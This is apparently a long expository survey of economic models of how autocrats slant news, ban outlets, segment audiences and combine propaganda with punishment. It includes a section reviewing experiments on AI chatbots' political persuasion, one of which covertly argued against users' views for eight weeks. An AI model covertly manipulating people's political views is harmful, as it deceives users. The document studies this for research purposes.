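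With two camps, support rises steeply as belief reaches the friendlier camp's thresholds, levels off, and rises steeply again at the other camp's thresholds. If the smoothed camps are around 0.3 and 0.7, a straight line touches the curve near 0.34 and 0.74 and lies above it in between, so the curve violates the crater property. Therefore, when competence is a matter of degree and society consists of two such camps, even a coarsely more convex curve does not guarantee more informative news.

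More disagreement does not always make news more honest, so a claim that it does has to specify which two societies are being compared. If both are monolithic or both are divided, their rulers have the same prior, and one density of thresholds is more dispersed than the other in Molavi and Gitmez's sense, then the ruler of the more dispersed society manipulates no more than the other ruler. A survey showing that one public is more split over its ruler than another is not enough to tell which public gets more honest news. A country whose moderates drift into two camps may get less honest news for some time before its news improves.

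## What if the ruler bans outlets and citizens can look elsewhere?

So far, the ruler has had a single station and decided how it slants the news. Many real rulers instead face existing outlets that favour them to different degrees, and must decide which to close. Citizens can also get information elsewhere, by checking the ruler's claims or asking a friend.

### Outlets with different standards

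*Censorship as optimal persuasion* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2022) treats competence as a matter of degree. As in Curello and Sinander's extension, θ runs from 0 to 1 and a citizen acts on her average estimate of it. Each outlet has a standard c, and it endorses the ruler if θ is at least c and criticises him otherwise. An outlet with a standard of 0.1 therefore endorses almost every ruler, while one with a standard of 0.9 endorses very few. The outlets never lie, and the ruler manipulates citizens only by closing some outlets.

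The ruler must choose which outlets to ban before he learns θ, because otherwise his choice would reveal it. Suppose that he already knew θ and that rulers of every quality closed the whole press. The best rulers would do better to leave it open and collect the endorsements, so citizens would conclude that a ruler who closes the press is not among the best. The best of the remaining rulers would then gain by leaving it open too, and this would continue until citizens could work out θ exactly. Kolotilin and colleagues defend the timing by arguing that a government cannot routinely interfere in daily coverage. That argument suits a decision about broadcasting licences better than a decision to shut a newspaper over a story it is about to print.

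If the density of thresholds has a single peak, the ruler closes every outlet whose standard is above some cutoff and permits the rest. In the Beta(2,2) society, with θ equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, this gives citizens the same information as the single station whose reports Curello and Sinander's ruler could design freely, and the cutoff is again 0.25. If θ is below 0.25, citizens can tell its exact value from which open outlets endorse him. If θ is above 0.25, all the open outlets endorse him and citizens estimate θ at 0.625. Closing outlets therefore gets this ruler 52.6 percent support on average, as much as writing the news himself would. He would get 50 percent with a free press or with no press.

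### Why the ruler closes the critics

The reason is easiest to see with only two outlets, a case *On Monotone Persuasion* also covers. Suppose the same Beta(2,2) society has one outlet with a standard of 0.25 and another with a standard of 0.75.

| Outlets left open | Citizens' possible estimates of θ | Expected support |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.125, 0.5 or 0.875 | 50.0% |
| Only the supportive one (0.25) | 0.125 or 0.625 | 52.3% |
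| Only the critical one (0.75) | 0.375 or 0.875 | 47.7% |
| Neither | 0.5 | 50.0% |

With the critical outlet closed, citizens can't tell a decent ruler from an excellent one. Half the time θ is between 0.25 and 0.75, and the closure raises their estimate from 0.5 to 0.625, which wins the ruler another 18.4 percent of citizens. A quarter of the time θ is above 0.75, and the closure lowers their estimate from 0.875 to 0.625, which loses him 27.3 percent. The gain comes twice as often as the loss, so he gains 2.3 percentage points on average. If thresholds were evenly spread, the two effects would cancel, since the estimate falls twice as far as it rises. He gains because there are fewer citizens towards the sceptical end.

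The result holds even if each citizen follows at most one outlet. When all outlets with standards below 0.25 are open, a citizen with a threshold of 0.1 needs only the outlet whose standard is 0.1, and a citizen with a threshold of 0.5 needs only the strictest open outlet. The 31.6 percent of citizens with thresholds above 0.625 never support the ruler, so no open outlet is useful to them.

Kolotilin and colleagues prove that a ruler closes more outlets when citizens are friendlier to him, just as he lies more to friendlier citizens. He permits only outlets with standards below about 0.03 in the sympathetic Beta(2,3) society, but permits those with standards up to 0.49 in the more sceptical Beta(3,2) society. Heavy censorship is therefore no sign that a ruler is unpopular. He closes fewer outlets if he also cares about citizens' welfare.

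In the model, the ruler loses nothing by closing an outlet, and citizens lose nothing by following one. Kolotilin and colleagues leave such losses to later research, and the ruler's can be large. In *Collateral Censorship*, Kronick and Marshall (2024) study RCTV, Venezuela's leading television channel, whose licence Hugo Chávez chose not to renew. Voters without cable could no longer watch it. Among them, Chávez lost more votes as punishment for this decision than he gained from their hearing less criticism. In Kronick and Marshall's model, friendlier coverage from the channel's competitors might make up for this loss.

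### Two humps of opinion

*On Monotone Persuasion* applies the same model to a society where the density of thresholds starts at a peak among the ruler's most loyal supporters, falls, rises to a second peak among sceptics and falls again. If rulers' competence varies widely compared with the distance between the two peaks, the ruler either closes every outlet or permits a single moderate one.

Suppose half the citizens are friendly, with thresholds from 0 to 0.4 that become steadily rarer as they rise. The other half are sceptics, with thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7 that are most common at 0.6. θ is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The ruler does best by permitting one outlet, with a standard of about 0.35. Its endorsement raises citizens' estimate to about 0.675, which wins all the friendly citizens and 97 percent of the sceptics. Its criticism lowers their estimate to about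 0.175, and 68 percent of the friendly citizens still support him. He averages 76 percent support, compared with 63 percent under a free press and 50 percent with no press.

The ruler closes the outlets that praise him most. An outlet with a standard of 0.05, for example, can only damage him, because its praise means little and its criticism would prove that he is hopeless, driving away nearly all his friends. If he permitted all the outlets with standards below 0.35, his support would fall by about a point.

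In other two-humped societies, the ruler does best with no outlets at all. Suppose 80 percent of citizens are friendly, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the rest have thresholds between 0.55 and 0.65. With no press, citizens estimate θ at 0.5, and all the friendly citizens support the ruler. An outlet with a standard of 0.3 would win him everyone's support 70 percent of the time, but the rest of the time its criticism would leave him with 24 percent. His support would average 77 percent, compared with 80 percent under no press.

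This seems to count against the idea that division brings freer news. It also differs from a society with a single dip, where the ruler tolerates his harshest critics. With the density 12(μ − 1/2)², he closes every outlet with a standard below 0.75 and permits all the stricter ones. Most sceptics in that society need near-certainty, so he wants citizens to be able to recognise an excellent ruler. In the two-humped example, no sceptic needs an estimate above 0.7. An endorsement that raised the estimate to 0.9 would come less often and persuade no more people, so he closes the strict outlets as well.

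The number of open outlets is a poor measure of how much citizens learn. One common measure of learning is the share of the variance in competence that citizens' estimates capture. That share is 68 percent with the single moderate outlet, which has a standard of 0.35, and 58 percent with the many supportive outlets that the ruler permits in the Beta(2,2) society.

The result also depends on how far apart the humps are. Suppose the density of thresholds is 2 at a threshold of 0, 0.5 at 0.2, 1.5 at 0.8 and zero at 1, with straight lines between these points. The ruler then permits a band of moderate outlets, with standards from about 0.37 to 0.63.

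### An opposition outlet

In *Censorship in Large Societies*, Heo and Zerbini (2024) model citizens who have one outlet controlled by the regime and one opposition outlet that is either unbiased or biased against the regime. The regime faces no penalty for closing the opposition outlet, so it would do so only to change what people believe. Its choice depends on how citizens are distributed on either side of the median citizen, so its best policy can differ between two societies with the same median.

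In polarized societies, Heo and Zerbini find that the regime's incentive to censor does not rise or fall steadily with the opposition outlet's slant. In a simpler benchmark, the ruler has less reason to close an outlet the more slanted it is. Suppose, as before, that the prior that the ruler is competent is 0.4 and that two equal camps have thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. Everyone hears both his station and an opposition outlet that never praises an incompetent ruler but sometimes criticises a competent one. If the opposition outlet is honest, closing it raises his expected support from 40 percent to 62.5 percent. If it criticises competent rulers half the time, closing it raises his support by 9 points, and if it always criticises them, closing it gains him nothing.

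Heo and Zerbini show that this relationship can fail when society is polarized. An observer then cannot infer how hostile an opposition newspaper is from the regime's decision to let it publish. All this applies to bans that affect everybody equally. In *Segment and Rule*, Heo and Zerbini (2026) instead study firewalls that only some citizens cross.

### Citizens who check for themselves

A citizen who doubts the news can sometimes find out the truth with some effort, perhaps by asking someone who works in a ministry or spending an evening with the official accounts. In *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) study how this affects a sender who wants people's support. Each person hears the public news, decides whether to check the true state of the world, and then decides whether to support the sender. Checking can hurt the sender when someone who heard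 good news learns that the state is bad, but it can also help when someone who would have refused support learns that the state is good.

The sender also has a cost of informing the public, equal to κ times the variance of the posteriors that his news produces. For a ruler, this might be the cost of independent audits or of statistics that people trust. The table applies the model to a ruler with a prior of 0.4 in the Beta(2,2) society. In the last column, citizens' costs of checking are spread evenly between 0 and half the loss from a wrong decision for someone with a threshold of 0.5.

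| Ruler's cost of informing, κ | σ0 if nobody can check | σ0 if checking is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1 (no information) |

When people can easily check the news, the ruler becomes more honest if informing them is no burden to him, but he lies more if it is. At κ = 1, he stops informing the public altogether, though the news he sends when nobody can check burdens him only as much as losing four percentage points of support.

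Whether he lies more or less depends on the posterior he was already aiming for. In this society, checking reduces his support most when good news raises the representative citizen's posterior to about 0.7. Above that, citizens are surer of him, and few of those who check find that the news was false. Closer to 0.5, the supporters he loses to checking are nearly balanced by the refusers he wins over when they check and find that he is competent. With κ = 0 he was aiming for 0.75, so he lies less, which raises the posterior further above 0.7. With κ = 0.5 he was aiming for 0.625, so he lies more, which lowers it.

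Citizens can even end up worse informed when checking becomes easier. Suppose everybody has a threshold of 0.5, the prior is 0.2 and κ is 2.5. The table shows what happens when the highest cost of checking falls from the full cost of a wrong decision to half of it.

| | Costs from 0 to 1 | Costs from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of good news | 40% | none sent |
| Citizens who check | 20% | 40% |
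| Citizens who end up knowing the truth | 80% | 40% |
| Citizens who decide wrongly | 10% | 12% |
| Citizens who support the ruler | 30% | 8% |

After the change, twice as many people check, but only half as many learn the truth. Before, bad news was always true, and on average 60 percent of citizens learned from it that the ruler was incompetent. Now the ruler provides no news, and most people don't find it worthwhile to check on their own. They spend less on checking, but their extra mistakes outweigh the saving.

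The ruler loses too, but he still prefers silence. If he kept sending the old news, everyone who heard good news would now check it, and half of them would find that he was incompetent. He would have 20 percent support, but the news would use up the equivalent of 15 points, leaving him worse off than with the 8 percent he gets by sending none. Lukyanov and Safaryan prove that citizens still lose if their thresholds differ slightly. But the loss depends on informing the public being expensive, and here the old news cost the ruler the equivalent of half the support it won. A state broadcaster can report the truth about as cheaply as anything else, so for ordinary news the top row of the first table seems a better guide to an autocracy. The lower rows may fit claims that people will believe only with expensive proof.

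### Who bothers to check

Citizens differ in how much they would gain from learning the truth. A citizen who would refuse the ruler without news gains p(1 − c) on average, because with probability p she learns that he deserves her support. One who would support him without news gains c(1 − p), because with probability 1 − p she learns that he doesn't. With a prior of 0.5, learning the truth is worth 0.25 to a citizen whose threshold is 0.5, but only 0.05 to one whose threshold is 0.1 or 0.9. The average is 0.16 in the Beta(2,2) society and 0.06 in the divided society with density 12(μ − 1/2)².

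Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, models this with voters who search for a fact and pass it on to everyone they are connected to. He calls one electorate more polarized than another if, on each side of the point of indifference, fewer voters lie between that point and any given position. The two societies just compared fit this definition. He proves that polarization reduces the share of voters who learn the truth, because people with extreme views search less and so have less to pass on. A voter whose own views have not changed then searches harder, since she can rely less on other people. That makes her more likely to learn facts that are hard to find, but less likely to learn easy ones.

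More connections also have mixed effects. Each voter can hear from more people, but voters all search less because they expect to hear from one another. In Ginzburg's model, they end up better informed about easy facts, such as how a politician voted, and less informed about hard ones, such as whether he is corrupt. An autocrat's competence looks like a hard fact, so by this reasoning a well-connected public would know less about it. In the model of Lukyanov and Safaryan, wider sharing of discoveries also reduces checking, and once people check more than half the time, it leaves fewer of them knowing the truth. They are still better off because they spend less on checking.

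Ginzburg's model has no ruler who slants the news, so it can't show how one would react to a polarized public that checks less. Judging by the table for the Beta(2,2) society, a ruler who informs people for free could lie more if they checked less. Molavi and Gitmez's theorem about divided societies doesn't cover this, because its citizens learn only from the ruler's station.

### News from a friend

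Friends can limit propaganda even if they only repeat it. In Sonin's *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks* (2025), citizens can follow the ruler's station, which slightly lowers their payoff, or hope that someone who follows it passes the news on. The simplest version has two identical citizens. Each gets a payoff of 1 if she supports a competent ruler or refuses to support an incompetent one, and 0 otherwise. The station's bad news is always true, so the ruler chooses only σ0. The table uses a prior of 0.4 and subtracts 0.1 from a citizen's payoff for following the news.

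| Chance that news passes between them | Who follows the station | σ0 | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both | 0.50 | 70% |
| 0.3 | both | 0.43 | 66% |
| 0.5 | both | 0.33 | 60% |
| 0.8 | one | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1 | one | 0.50 | 70% |

If the two citizens never talk, each has to follow the station herself, and the ruler can lie up to half the time (σ0 = 0.5) before the news stops being worth following. If they sometimes talk, each is tempted to skip the station and rely on the other, so the ruler has to make the news more accurate to keep them both. Once they talk more than about 59 percent of the time, he does better to let one of them follow the station and pass its reports on, and he can go back to lying half the time. His support is lowest at that threshold, about 56 percent.

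Propaganda is strongest when citizens are isolated or when news reaches everybody, and weakest in between. Sonin connects the first case to Hannah Arendt's claim in 1951 that totalitarian leaders can expect complete loyalty only from people without family, friends or even acquaintances. In the model, a dictator wants isolation for a different reason, because isolated citizens have no friends to tell them anything that contradicts him.

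The same reasoning applies to whom the ruler should try to reach. Suppose one citizen knows everybody and the others know only her. If news passes easily, he wants her to follow the station and spread its reports. If it passes less easily, her friends would stop following the station because they might hear from her anyway. He may then do better if they follow the station and she hears the news from them. When news hardly passes at all, he wants everyone to follow it.

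Citizens in this model all have the same prior and the same threshold, so the limit on the ruler's lying comes from the cost of following the news and the chance of hearing it for free, not from diversity. Two countries with equally divided publics could have differently slanted news if people in one talk to their neighbours more.

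## Can the ruler tell different people different things?

Sceptical neighbours protect a moderate citizen only because the ruler must send everyone the same news. If he could send her one report and them another, he would have no reason to be so honest with her. Whether he can do this depends on what determines who hears which report: the citizens' own choice, the price of access, or his knowledge of each person's views.

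### Citizens who choose their own station

Suppose the ruler and all citizens initially put the probability that he is competent at 0.4. Half the citizens, the moderates, support him if they think that probability is at least 0.5. The other half, the sceptics, support him only if they think it is at least 0.8. The ruler opens one station for each group. Both stations always praise him when he is competent. When he is incompetent, the moderates' station praises him two thirds of the time and the sceptics' station one sixth of the time. If each group watched only its own station, the moderates would support him 80 percent of the time and the sceptics 50 percent, for an average of 65 percent.

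But the moderates gain nothing from their own station, because its good news only just persuades them. They would gain 0.15 from the sceptics' station, so they switch to it. The ruler then gets 50 percent support from everybody, the same as he would get from his best single station.

The ruler can keep moderates from switching to the sceptics' station by making the two stations equally attractive to them. Suppose the sceptics' station reports good news in half of the good states and one in twelve of the bad ones, while the moderates' station reports it in every good state and five in twelve of the bad ones. Each station is worth 0.075 to a moderate, so she has no reason to switch. But a single station with three reports could win him exactly the same support from each group in each state. It would report "excellent" whenever the sceptics' station would have reported good news, and "good"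 often enough that, in each state, the two favourable reports together are as frequent as good news on the moderates' station. Sceptics would support the ruler only after "excellent", and moderates after either.

In this part of Gitmez and Sonin's model, each citizen follows one station from a menu that the ruler designs. He cannot see her views, so he has to rely on her to choose the station meant for her. Gitmez and Sonin prove that, for any menu, some public message would lead every citizen to act in each state as she does under the menu. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, had proved the equivalent result for people who share a prior and differ in their preferences.

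The reason lies in what a station is worth to a citizen. If she has a threshold of c and supports the ruler after good news, her expected gain is

pσ1 − c × (chance of good news).

On a graph of a citizen's gain against her threshold c, each station is a straight line whose downward slope is the chance of good news. Each citizen picks the station whose line is highest at her c, so the best available gain is a curve made of the highest parts of these lines. The steepness of the curve at c is the chance that a citizen with threshold c supports the ruler.

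A single public station produces the same kind of curve, and its steepness at c is the chance that a report raises belief to c or more. So the ruler can take the curve from any menu and design one station whose reports raise belief to each threshold or above with the probability given by the curve's steepness there. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs these reports produce need only average to p. They do, because their average equals the total drop in the curve, from p at a threshold of 0 to zero at a threshold of 1.

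The argument also covers citizens with different priors, since each ranks stations the same way as her counterpart who shares the ruler's prior. Gitmez and Sonin took another route because they could not reuse the main proof from the 2017 paper. That proof relies on Blackwell's ordering, and therefore on people reaching the same belief when they hear the same report.

Gitmez and Sonin assume that each citizen follows only one station, and defend this by pointing to limits on time and attention. Dropping the assumption would not help the ruler, because citizens who could follow several stations would follow all of them, and everybody would then have the same news again.

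The assumption that citizens have only two possible actions matters more. Suppose they can oppose the ruler, vote for him, or vote for him and also march at his rallies. A citizen then has two thresholds, one for voting and one for marching, and the gain she gets from a station no longer determines how often she takes each action. A single station may therefore be unable to reproduce the effects of a menu of stations. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017), in the *Supplement to "Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver"*, show that with more than two actions, a sender can generally achieve more with a menu than with one public message. A ruler who needs some people to vote and others to march may benefit from separate stations.

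### A firewall that some people cross

Citizens in that argument care only about information, and every station is free. Heo and Zerbini drop both assumptions in *Segment and Rule*. The ruler blocks foreign news with a firewall and sets the price of crossing it, such as the cost of a VPN subscription. People who cross get foreign news as well as films, sports and social media that he has banned.

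In the opening example, the prior is 0.5 and the foreign outlet always reveals the truth. That information is worth 0.5c to a citizen who would otherwise support the ruler and 0.5(1 − c) to one who would not. Suppose the banned entertainment is worth another 0.51c, so it appeals more to people who like the ruler less. Crossing is then worth at most 0.505 to any supporter and slightly more to every opponent. If the ruler sets the price at 0.505, only opponents cross. His supporters keep supporting him because they don't see the foreign outlet, and his opponents switch to supporting him whenever it shows that he is competent.

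If thresholds follow the Beta(2,2) density, the ruler gets 75 percent support on average. He would get 50 percent if nobody could cross or if everybody could, and 56 percent with his best single station. He doesn't need to know anything about individual citizens. A citizen with a threshold of 0.3 would also find the foreign news useful, but it is worth less than 0.505 to her.

Gitmez and Sonin's result depends on a citizen's choice of station revealing how much she values the news. Her choice reveals this when stations are free and offer only information, and a supporter can then always choose the more informative station. Here that station charges a price, which stops supporters from choosing it, and opponents pay partly for the entertainment.

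The ruler can add a station of his own. Heo and Zerbini assume that he can commit to its reporting rule, as in the earlier sections, and that the foreign outlet never praises an incompetent ruler but may fail to praise a competent one. The table applies their formula to the Beta(2,2) society with a prior of 0.4, assuming that the people who cross are exactly those whom the ruler's own good news would not persuade.

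| Foreign outlet | σ0 of the ruler's station | Expected support |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach it | 0.22 | 45.0% |
| Reports half of the good states | 0.51 | 50.3% |
| Reports all of the good states | 1 | 61.1% |

As the foreign outlet becomes more honest, the ruler's own station becomes less honest, because the foreign outlet persuades the sceptics for him. In the last row, his station praises him every night. The 35 percent of citizens with thresholds of 0.4 or less always support him, and the rest support him whenever he is competent. A citizen with a threshold of 0.35 now has an expected gain of 0.05, the same as with no news, compared with 0.21 when she shared a station with the sceptics.

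This works only if opponents are keener than everyone else to cross, and information alone makes them less keen, because news is worth most to people who are nearly undecided. In the last row, the truth is worth 0.18 to a citizen with a threshold of 0.3 and only 0.04 to one with a threshold of 0.9, so a price low enough for the strong opponent would also let the supporter in. The banned entertainment must be worth enough more to opponents to reverse that order. For this row, its value must rise with c at a rate of more than 0.4. If it rises too slowly, Heo and Zerbini find that the ruler does best to set a price nobody will pay and rely on his own station. At intermediate rates, he may make his own station less informative than he would otherwise choose, so that the value of foreign news falls less steeply among his opponents.

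He can also shape people's tastes more directly. Heo and Zerbini point out that China lets in films with broad appeal, such as *Jurassic World*, and bans ones that appeal mostly to opponents, such as the documentary *Eternal Spring*. It also invests in patriotic war films that please the government's base. In their account, these choices affect who wants to cross the firewall, even if the films contain no information.

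A simpler explanation for a leaky firewall is that the government cannot build a better one, or that businesses need access. Heo and Zerbini reply that if a government wanted to keep everybody out and could make crossing quite difficult, its fiercest opponents would not cross, because news would hardly ever change what they do. Limited evidence from China and Iran suggests that they do cross. However, a deliberately leaky firewall works only if foreign news also wins some of these opponents over. Heo and Zerbini cite experiments in China and Rwanda in which VPN access lowered support among the regime's supporters, which fits their account, but in Rwanda it had no effect on opponents.

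### A message for each citizen

If the ruler knows every citizen's threshold and can message each one privately, he can treat each citizen as if she were the whole population. The results for identical citizens then apply to each person separately.

With a prior of 0.4, the ruler lies 67 percent of the time to someone with a threshold of 0.5, 29 percent to someone with a threshold of 0.7, and 7 percent to someone with a threshold of 0.9. The table compares his expected support with what he gets from his best single station.

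| Thresholds | One station for everybody | A message for each citizen |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Beta(3,3) | 47.9% | 79.3% |
| Beta(2,2) | 45.0% | 78.4% |
| 12(μ − 1/2)² | 55.0% | 73.2% |

With one station, the ruler gets 35 percentage points less support from the Beta(2,2) society than from identical citizens. With private messages, the gap is less than two points. Private messages also remove the protection that diversity gave citizens, so every citizen is exactly as well off as she would be with no news. The most sceptical citizens hear fewer lies than they would from the single station, but they don't benefit, because the ruler makes each person's good news only just strong enough to persuade her.

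Gitmez and Sonin regard the case where a ruler can tell different people different things as almost trivial in theory and very hard to bring about. He would have to know each person's views, and sceptics have good reason to hide theirs. Sometimes he can instead use an existing label, such as party membership, as a rough guide to loyalty. When Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, local party secretaries received the speech in writing, ordinary party members heard it read aloud at special meetings, and officials kept it secret from everyone else.

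The ruler would also have to stop people from comparing messages. In the Beta(2,2) society, if he is incompetent, 36 percent of citizens receive either bad news or nothing that would make them support him. Some of the bad news proves he is incompetent, because his station never criticises a competent ruler. If a sceptic forwards her bad news to a moderate friend, it completely cancels the effect of the friend's good news.

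### Separate messages and majorities

*Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) studies a platform that wants candidate A to win an election whether or not A is the better candidate. A and B are equally likely to be better. Each voter has a private hint that is right 55 percent of the time, and she votes for the candidate who seems more likely to be better. Without the platform, the better candidate wins any very large election, because about 55 percent of voters have the right hint. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785.

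When A is better, the platform tells everyone so. When B is better, it tells a random 70 percent of voters that A is better and tells the others the truth. A voter who hears that A is better thinks there is at least a 54 percent chance that this is true, even if her hint favoured B, so she votes for A. A wins every election, with 70 percent of the vote when B is better. Television sends every voter the same message, so the same rule would lose A every vote in 30 percent of the elections in which B is better.

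This platform has no information about individual voters. It applies the same rule to all of them but draws each person's message separately. Separate draws don't help a ruler who wants to maximize his average support, because A's average share of the vote is 85 percent either way. They do help a ruler who needs only a majority, because he can keep the number of voters who get bad news at any one time small enough that he always has a majority.

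Gradwohl and colleagues find that if all voters' hints are equally accurate, the platform can guarantee A's victory as long as that accuracy is at most √2/2, or about 71 percent. Above that, it cannot change the winner. If the platform also knows which candidate each voter's hint favors, it can try to persuade only the voters whose hints favor B. When B is better, A then gets a vote share of 2(1 − q), where q is the accuracy, so the platform succeeds up to an accuracy of 75 percent, only slightly higher than without this knowledge.

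Telling voters different things helps the platform much more when they differ in how well informed they are. Suppose half of them have hints that are right 60 percent of the time and the other half have hints that are right 70 percent of the time. The platform could swing an electorate made up entirely of either group. In the mixed electorate, when B is better, B still gets at least 52 percent of the vote if the platform has to use one rule for everyone, but A wins with 59 percent if it can use a different rule for each group. Voters' differences therefore protect them here too, but only while the platform has to treat them alike. Voters in this model never compare messages, although in the television example above, anyone the platform tells that B is better has proof of it.

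### Does tailoring make AI more persuasive?

A chatbot seems to give the ruler two things he lacks, because it can ask each person what she thinks and reply to her alone. Researchers have begun to measure how much more persuasive a chatbot is when it adapts to the person it is talking to.

The largest test is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The models were told to argue for a particular position on one of 707 issues. On average, participants' ratings moved 9.4 points more than a control group's.

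The researchers tried three kinds of tailoring. They gave some models the person's initial rating and her reasons for it. They trained others further on conversations that came with this information and nine more facts, such as her age and party. In the third version, a second model with the same facts picked the reply it predicted would persuade her most. Together, these methods added 0.43 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method in any of the experiments added more than one point.

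Telling a model to pack its argument with facts and evidence did much more than tailoring. It added 2.29 points compared with only telling the model to be persuasive. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so tailoring had about the same effect as one and a half extra claims. Asking for more facts also made the models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

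Results from smaller studies are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which political messages that GPT-4 tailored to up to nine personal attributes were, on average, no more persuasive than a well-written generic message. In other work the survey covers, messages matched to people's personalities were generally more persuasive than unmatched ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), tailored appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, and a ruler whose citizens hide their views would often tailor messages wrongly.

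More recent models are very persuasive even without tailoring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win cash prizes. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The models' advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups of listeners examined. If giving people a lot of information persuades nearly everybody, tailoring can add less.

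These political experiments all measured what people thought, but a ruler also cares about what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions after talking to an AI model. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. The approaches that changed the most minds did not win the most signatures, and the fact-heavy approach was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The researchers therefore warn that comparisons of personalized and generic messages may be misleading if they measure only attitudes.

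They also found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, and won signatures mainly from people who did. This suggests that a cruder kind of targeting, giving doubters information and asking supporters to act, might work better than adjusting the wording for each person. This targeting also involves more than two actions, and in that situation separate messages can achieve more than a public one.

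These experiments paid people to talk about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who weren't paid to do so. They built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's own view of a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

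Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a hypothetical ballot, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points. The quiet chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4 percent of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen an issue connected to work and money and had added features to encourage economic topics. Four in ten people never encountered it. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject heard more of the arguments, but their opinions did not change more than other people's.

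None of this tests the ruler's private messages directly. In the theory, the ruler tailors how often he lies to each citizen, and she knows the rule he applies to her. In the experiments, the models tailored their arguments and wording, and nobody told people how often the models made false claims. A small gain from tailoring arguments and wording therefore doesn't rule out a large gain from lying more to people who need less convincing. The largest test of tailoring used models from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make better use of what they know about a person.

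The field experiment suggests that a private channel also has drawbacks. People who used the quietly persuasive chatbot were more likely to think it biased and less willing to keep using it. In the United States they can easily switch to another one, but a ruler who has blocked the alternatives would have less reason to worry about annoying them.

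## What if the ruler can also use force or change opinions?

So far the ruler has only slanted the news to suit the citizens he has. He can also change the citizens, by punishing or removing people who oppose him or by shaping people's opinions so that they want something different. When citizens' thresholds change, the amount of lying that benefits him changes too.

### Why punishment makes lying easier

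Suppose a citizen loses r if she opposes the ruler, whether or not the ruler is competent. Supporting him becomes more attractive by r, so her threshold for doing so falls from c to c − r. Because r depends on both the chance and the severity of punishment, it can be large even if the police reach few people. Gitmez and Sonin, who built this model, give the example of Stalin's Great Terror, in which the state executed about 700,000 people and sent 800,000 more to jails and labour camps, together only about 1 percent of the Soviet population.

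The ruler can lie more to less demanding citizens, as the formula for identical citizens showed. The table applies that formula with a prior of 0.4 and a cost of 0.8.

| Punishment r | Threshold | σ0 | Expected support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.17 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 100% |

If the ruler's station always reported the truth, none of these punishments would increase his support. Everybody would support him after good news even without punishment, and after bad news citizens would be certain that he was incompetent, so their belief in his competence would be below even the lowest threshold in the table. A ruler with no station would gain nothing from punishment until r reached 0.4. With his best station, each extra 0.1 of punishment adds more support than the one before, from 7 points for the first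 to 20 for the last.

Most of the harm to citizens is not punishment, so a count of prisoners would miss it. When r is 0.3, a citizen is worse off by exactly 0.3 than she would be without the threat, but she opposes the ruler only 20 percent of the time, so the punishment she suffers averages 0.06. The other 0.24 comes from supporting incompetent rulers whom she would have opposed without the threat.

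Gitmez and Sonin prove a similar result for citizens who share a cost but have different priors. The ruler lies more when punishment is harsher. Punishing people is also costly for him in their model, so when that cost falls, he uses more force and also slants the news more. Economists call force and slanted news complements because having more of one makes the other worth using more.

### Purging the sceptics

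The ruler can also purge the population before he sends any news. In Gitmez and Sonin's model, the secret police label each citizen loyal or sceptical, and the ruler removes everyone labelled sceptical. The police make mistakes, but they are more likely to label a citizen loyal if her prior is higher. Under mild conditions, the ruler lies more to the people who remain than he would have lied to the whole population.

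In the earlier society, where citizens' priors follow the Beta(2,2) density and everyone has a cost of 0.5, the ruler's best σ0 was 0.58 and his expected support was 52 percent. Suppose the police remove half of those who are sure he is incompetent, a quarter of those with a prior of 0.5, and nobody who is sure he is competent. This removes a quarter of the population. For the remaining citizens, his best σ0 rises to about 0.80, and his expected support among them rises to 57 percent.

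The purge leaves the ruler with fewer supporters as well as fewer opponents. Out of every 1,000 original citizens, the number who support him falls from 520 to 425, because the police also take people he could have persuaded. The number who oppose him falls further, from 480 to 325. A purge like this is therefore more useful to a ruler who fears mass protests than to one who needs people to attend his own rallies.

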